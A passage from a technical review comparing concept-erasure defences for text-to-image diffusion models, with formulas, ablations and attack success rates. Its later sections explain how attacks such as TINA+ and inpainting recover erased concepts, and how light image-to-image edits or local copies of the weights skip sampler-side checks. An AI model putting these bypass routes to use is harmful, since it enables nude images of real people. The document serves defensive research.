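A picture with a neutral score of 0.8 and an unsafe score of 0.1 therefore gets 0.6, and one with the scores reversed gets −1.5. With this reward alone, the model could drift towards any harmless picture, regardless of the prompt, so the second part, r_align, adds two CLIP similarities. One compares the picture with its own automatic caption, with sexual words filtered out, and the other with a description of a clothed person. Han and Li rescale both parts to between 0 and 1 and weight them equally.

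They also add a small trainable layer, the Safe Adapter, to the cross-attention layers. It processes only the last four token positions, which contain padding in a short prompt, so it can change the effect of the whole prompt without altering the meaningful words at the front.

All of this training starts from a few text prompts, so it isn't obvious why it should help with pictures. One explanation is that the erased words now steer the model towards clothing, and half of the denoising steps are enough to redraw the picture with clothes. Every prompt in the test named nudity, so the results can't distinguish this effect from a change in how the model treats the picture itself. Repeating the test with an empty prompt would help separate the two, because the prompt would no longer steer the model.

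The second column of figures is closer to how real photographs are abused, where the user supplies a picture of a clothed person and asks the model for a nude version. ForceForget's result of zero is encouraging, but it comes from a single starting image. The main image-to-image results cover only nudity and don't include the base model.

The method takes about 12 GPU-hours to train. It raised FID from 19.59 to 26.73, the second-largest increase in the table, and lowered the CLIP score for ordinary prompts from 31.33 to 30.53. But it preserved other people well, since a detector still recognised 90.7 percent of the celebrities that Han and Li asked the model to draw.

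### Reshaping what the model generates

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, begin with the distribution of pictures that an erased model should produce. Of all the distributions that contain little enough of the concept, they choose the one closest to the base model's. For a picture x and a prompt y, this is

p*(x | y) ∝ p_0(x | y) · exp(−β · E(x))

where p_0 is the base model's distribution and E(x), the forget energy, measures how strongly the picture shows the concept. If β · E(x) is 5, the picture becomes about 0.7 percent as likely as before, relative to pictures with zero energy. Those harmless pictures keep their relative probabilities, so the method needs no replacement concept such as "building" for "church".

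In practice, the energy depends on s(x), the picture's average CLIP similarity to a few phrases that name the concept:

E(x) = 0 if s(x) ≤ τ, and otherwise E(x) = λ · (exp(a · (s(x) − τ)) − 1)

Here λ, which also absorbs β, sets the strength, and a sets how steeply the energy rises. The threshold τ protects pictures that only slightly resemble the concept. When George and colleagues erased the cartoon character Pikachu without a threshold, forgetting was complete, but accuracy on related concepts fell to 8 percent. With τ at 0.22, forgetting was 99 percent and accuracy on related concepts was 76 percent.

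During training, the model estimates the clean picture at each sampled step and calculates how a small change to the latent would change that picture's energy. It then learns a correction to the base model's denoising that lowers the energy, plus a smaller term for errors in the estimate. When the estimated picture is below the threshold, the energy adds nothing to the correction.

ESD's derivation starts from a similar formula, with P_0(c | x)^η in place of the energy term. TILDE's energy depends only on the picture, so its target applies to every prompt, including the empty one. However, its standard training generates pictures from random noise using 30 prompts about the concept. Like ESD's training, it doesn't directly constrain the null-text prediction and never uses user-supplied latents. TILDE may therefore have the same gap between target and training that weakened ESD.

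TILDE's main experiments use only text prompts, so they provide no evidence about image or latent inputs. For four everyday objects, TILDE achieved 97 percent forgetting, compared with 74 percent for ESD-u and 62 percent for UCE. Its accuracy on related concepts was 72 percent, better than ESD-u's 58 percent but below UCE's 87 percent. On general prompts, its accuracy was 86 percent, compared with 89 percent for the base model.

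George and colleagues also tried ordinary reward maximisation to erase Pikachu. Forgetting stayed at 98 percent, but accuracy on general prompts fell to 33 percent, compared with 88 percent for TILDE. ForceForget builds on the same kind of reward training, which helps explain why it needs a second reward for content.

### Redirecting pictures of the concept

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from the group that developed TINA+, propose a defence in *VISUALERASE* that closes both of ESD's gaps. They train on pairs of pictures with the same content, one with the concept and one without it. For Van Gogh's style, they took 100 source pictures and used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ControlNets to make ten realistic versions of each, keeping the scene and layout.

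Let z_src be the latent of the source picture and z_ref that of its counterpart. VisualErase adds noise to the source in the usual way to get z_t, then trains the denoiser to predict

ε_target = (z_t − √ᾱ_t · z_ref) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

This is the noise prediction for which DDIM's estimate of the clean latent is exactly the counterpart. Substituting the noising formula for z_t gives

ε_target = ε + √(ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)) · (z_src − z_ref)

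In effect, the model learns to remove whatever distinguishes a Van Gogh from its realistic version as if it were noise. The difference is multiplied by 0.1 when ᾱ_t is 0.01, by 1 when it is 0.5 and by about 2 when it is 0.81. The correction is therefore largest when the latent shows the painting clearly, which is when ESD's steering away from the concept nearly vanishes.

The denoiser must meet this target with both the source picture's prompt and an empty prompt. If it does so exactly, the two predictions are equal and guidance has no difference to amplify. A third loss, which Xiang and colleagues call counterpart retention, limits damage to other images by keeping the model's prediction on a noised counterpart close to the base model's.

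An ablation on Van Gogh's style shows what each part contributes. The table gives the success rate of TINA+, which works under null text.

| Training | TINA+ success (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 76 | 14.0 |
| Prompted prediction only | 66 | 16.0 |
| Null-text prediction only | 2 | 25.3 |
| Both predictions | 0 | 22.0 |
| Both, with counterpart retention | 0 | 14.7 |

This is good evidence that the null-text prediction matters. With the same training pictures and targets, training only the prompted prediction barely weakened the attack, while training the null-text prediction almost stopped it. Training the null-text prediction also considerably reduced image quality, but counterpart retention then reversed most of that loss.

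Robustness also depends on which layers are trained. When Xiang and colleagues applied the full method only to the key and value matrices in cross-attention, which UCE edits, TINA+ still succeeded in 46 percent of cases. Training only self-attention reduced that to zero, but a search for altered prompts succeeded in 6 percent of cases. They therefore train both kinds of attention layer for styles and people.

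### How far to trust the zeros

The TINA+ success rates below are in percent. The last column gives VisualErase's FID, compared with 14.0 for the base model.

| Concept and detector | Base model | ESD | STEREO | VisualErase | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 76.0 | 60.0 | 46.0 | 0.0 | 14.7 |
| One celebrity | 100.0 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| Nudity, combined evaluator | 42.4 | 39.0 | 47.5 | 0.0 | 15.5 |
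| Nudity, NudeNet | 100.0 | 86.4 | 97.5 | 19.5 | 15.5 |

The two nudity rows describe the same models, but they differ because Xiang and colleagues replaced NudeNet alone with a stricter evaluator that combines NudeNet and a vision-language model. They show that NudeNet also flags censor-like blur, men's torsos, armour and puppets. On 83 labelled images, the new evaluator raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 positives, and they had chosen its thresholds using those same images.

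VisualErase resists TINA+ much better than the other erasure methods do, with either evaluator. When measured with NudeNet, TINA+ succeeded in at least 73.7 percent of cases against each of the others. VisualErase's advantage is less certain against text attacks, since UnlearnDiffAtk, also measured with NudeNet, succeeded in 30.5 percent of cases against it and 25.4 percent against STEREO.

False alarms may also account for some of SafeGen's 81.2 percent failure rate. SafeGen deliberately steers pictures towards corrupted versions, and Han and Li counted failures with NudeNet, which may have flagged blurred images that show nothing explicit.

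Xiang and colleagues erased tench but reported only example images, because the ImageNet classifier often labelled fishing scenes, blurred objects and other fish as tench. Tench scores in other studies that use an ImageNet classifier may therefore be too high.

A larger limitation is that TINA+ is the only one of the seven attacks that doesn't work through text. Largely the same researchers designed TINA+ and VisualErase, and VisualErase trains the same prediction that TINA+ uses. VisualErase may also withstand image-to-image generation, since it trains on noised pictures of the concept, but the paper reports no tests of this or of inpainting, adapters or retraining. Nor does it report whether the pictures used for TINA+ were separate from the training pictures.

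Training VisualErase to erase Van Gogh's style took 14.2 minutes on one H100 graphics card, compared with 30.0 minutes for STEREO, not counting the time needed to prepare the pictures.

### Intervening while the picture forms

IRECE, the defence that *M-ErasureBench* introduces alongside its tests, tries to find the concept in the half-finished picture and overwrite it. It acts once, about a fifth of the way through generation. At that step it feeds the concept's name to the cross-attention layers and adds up their attention maps, which show how strongly each position matches the name. Positions above a threshold form a mask M, and IRECE replaces the latent there with fresh Gaussian noise ξ:

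z_t ← (1 − M) · z_t + M · ξ

The erased model then continues denoising, in effect filling in the missing part of the picture. This works at an early step because ᾱ_t is only about 0.04, so pure noise is close to the input the denoiser was trained on at that step. At a later step, a patch of pure noise would be far noisier than its surroundings.

The table shows how often the erased class appeared after inversion through the erased model with an empty prompt, the hardest setting in the benchmark.

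| Erasure method | Without IRECE (%) | With IRECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.9 | 35.1 |
| Receler | 94.4 | 42.2 |
| UCE | 94.9 | 54.4 |

The concept still returns in a third to a half of the images. UCE may benefit least because it edits the matrix that turns the concept's name into keys, so the erased model's attention maps may no longer locate the concept well. This explanation applies only if the maps come from the erased model, as they do in the supplement's algorithm for this setting. The paper's main text takes them from the base model.

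In the paper's examples, IRECE removed airplanes and ships almost entirely and replaced cats and dogs with other content, while the rest of each picture stayed similar. The main results don't measure image quality or show what happens to pictures without the concept. An attention map has some higher and lower values even when the concept is absent, so a poorly chosen threshold could make IRECE overwrite part of such a picture.

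Meng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Corrector*, first check whether the concept is there. In a 50-step run, they pause with 40 steps left and again with 20 left, decode the model's current estimate of the finished picture, and ask a vision-language model whether it shows the concept. If it does, the remaining steps use a different attention calculation:

output = (1 − M) · softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V + M · softmax(a_t · Q·K_nᵀ / √d) · V_n

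The keys K_n and values V_n come from a replacement description, such as a clothed person. After the first check, M covers only the positions that match the concept. After the second, it covers the whole picture, because few steps remain and a painting style has no single location. The factor a_t is at most 1 and evens out the attention weights. Without it, the token that marks the start of the prompt can take most of the weight, leaving the replacement with little effect.

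On Stable Diffusion 2.1, ordinary prompts produced birds in 89.5 percent of images without Concept Corrector and 3.5 percent with it. For Van Gogh's style, the rate fell from 99.5 to 2.0 percent. Meng and colleagues also tested inpainting with MMA-Diffusion's adjusted pictures, which are designed to produce nudity. The attack succeeded in 19.3 percent of cases against Concept Corrector, compared with 26.4 percent for SalUn, 37.7 percent for MACE and 69.7 percent for ESD. They don't report the attack's success rate against the unprotected model.

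The inpainting test used MMA-Diffusion, which targets Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, not the vision-language model that Concept Corrector uses. An attacker who targeted that model might do better.

On ordinary captions, Concept Corrector hardly changed an aesthetic score (6.25 to 6.24) but lowered the CLIP score from 31.73 to 30.81. The method changes the base model's picture only when its checks find something, so the drop means that it intervened in some of the pictures. Some interventions may have been correct, since a caption about a living room can produce a couch without naming one.

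### What a service can enforce

IRECE and Concept Corrector are extra code around the sampler. Users of a hosted service can't skip that code because it runs on the service's computers, but anyone who has the weights can leave it out. IRECE's largest improvements therefore apply to an unusual situation, in which an attacker uses the erased model's weights to compute starting noise but generates the image through a service that accepts the noise and runs IRECE.

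Image-to-image generation can bypass these defences even on a service. If the user asks for only light changes, generation starts late in the schedule. Concept Corrector misses its first check when fewer than 40 of the 50 steps remain and both checks when fewer than 20 remain. IRECE intervenes only once, before the halfway point, so a run that starts halfway misses it. A service would have to move the checks according to where generation begins, which should be easy for Concept Corrector. IRECE would also need to match its noise to the later step.

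Only a change to the weights stays in place when someone downloads the model. A service, however, can combine such a change with IRECE, which runs on top of a model from which another method has already erased the concept.

The published tests overlap so little that they can't rank the methods.

| Method | Non-text test | Connection between test and method |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGen, Co-Erasing | Image-to-image | Independent; Han and Li ran the test |
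| ForceForget | Image-to-image | Own test, but training used only prompts |
| TILDE | None in the main experiments | – |
| VisualErase | Inversion with TINA+ | Built to resist this kind of attack |
| IRECE | Inverted noise | Built for the benchmark's hardest setting |
| Concept Corrector | Inpainting with altered pictures | Other researchers' attack, aimed at a different detector |

None of these results covers image-prompt adapters or ControlNet. RECALL and REFORGE, which adjust an uploaded picture to bring the concept back, would be a harder test of ForceForget and VisualErase than the unaltered pictures in Han and Li's experiment.

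### Can a model lose a concept completely?

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky and colleagues found at least ten different seeds for each picture they tried and suggested that erasing a concept completely may be intractable. VisualErase seems to contradict this, since 50 attempts with TINA+ found no seed that brought back Van Gogh's style. Xiang and colleagues conclude that redirecting visual generation erases concepts more completely than redirecting text.

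The two results are compatible so far. Zero successes in 50 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent, and TINA+ is only one way to search for seeds. Rusanovsky and colleagues tested nine earlier methods, none of which trains the null-text prediction on pictures of the concept the way VisualErase does. Xiang and colleagues did not try the many-seeds experiment on VisualErase.

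VisualErase may do better on that test. If the model met its training target exactly, every noised version of a Van Gogh painting would lead to the realistic counterpart. Any seed for the painting would then have to lie outside the ordinary noised latents, where random sampling would rarely find it. Real training can't achieve this at high noise, where a painting and its counterpart are almost indistinguishable. Measuring the likelihood of the seeds would show how close the model comes to the target.

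A score of zero also doesn't show that the model has lost Van Gogh's style. Zhu and colleagues' dog-face model could reconstruct churches, so a model trained without any Van Goghs might well reconstruct one too. VisualErase instead turns the painting into a realistic scene, so its denoiser must respond differently to his style than to other pictures, which it may do by detecting the style.

Suppose a model trained without Van Gogh reconstructed his style in 30 percent of cases. With 76 percent for the base model and 0 for VisualErase, the recovered share would be (0 − 30) / (76 − 30), or about −65 percent. A negative share would mean that VisualErase suppresses the style to below the level of a model never trained on it, which is good protection but not the same as removal.

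Further training could help show whether VisualErase suppresses a concept or removes it. Researchers could fine-tune the VisualErase model on ordinary photographs, with no paintings, and then ask for a Van Gogh. If his style returned, the model must have kept the knowledge despite the redirection, because the photographs could hardly have taught it. If his style didn't return, the result would be less clear, because the redirection might have survived the training.

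Whether complete erasure is possible therefore depends on the standard. If the standard is that no seed can produce the concept, even a model that never learned it would probably fail. George and colleagues adopt the more reasonable standard that an erased model should match one trained from scratch without the unwanted data.

The FADE score estimates how far an erased model is from one that never learned the style, by comparing how likely each model's pictures are under the other model. It is 0 only if their distributions are identical. Averaged over artistic styles, TILDE scored 130, UCE 138 and ESD-x 200. Scissorhands scored 150, better than ESD-x, even though it had badly damaged ordinary images (FID 171.3). TILDE's narrow lead is therefore weak evidence that it comes close to a model that never learned the style.
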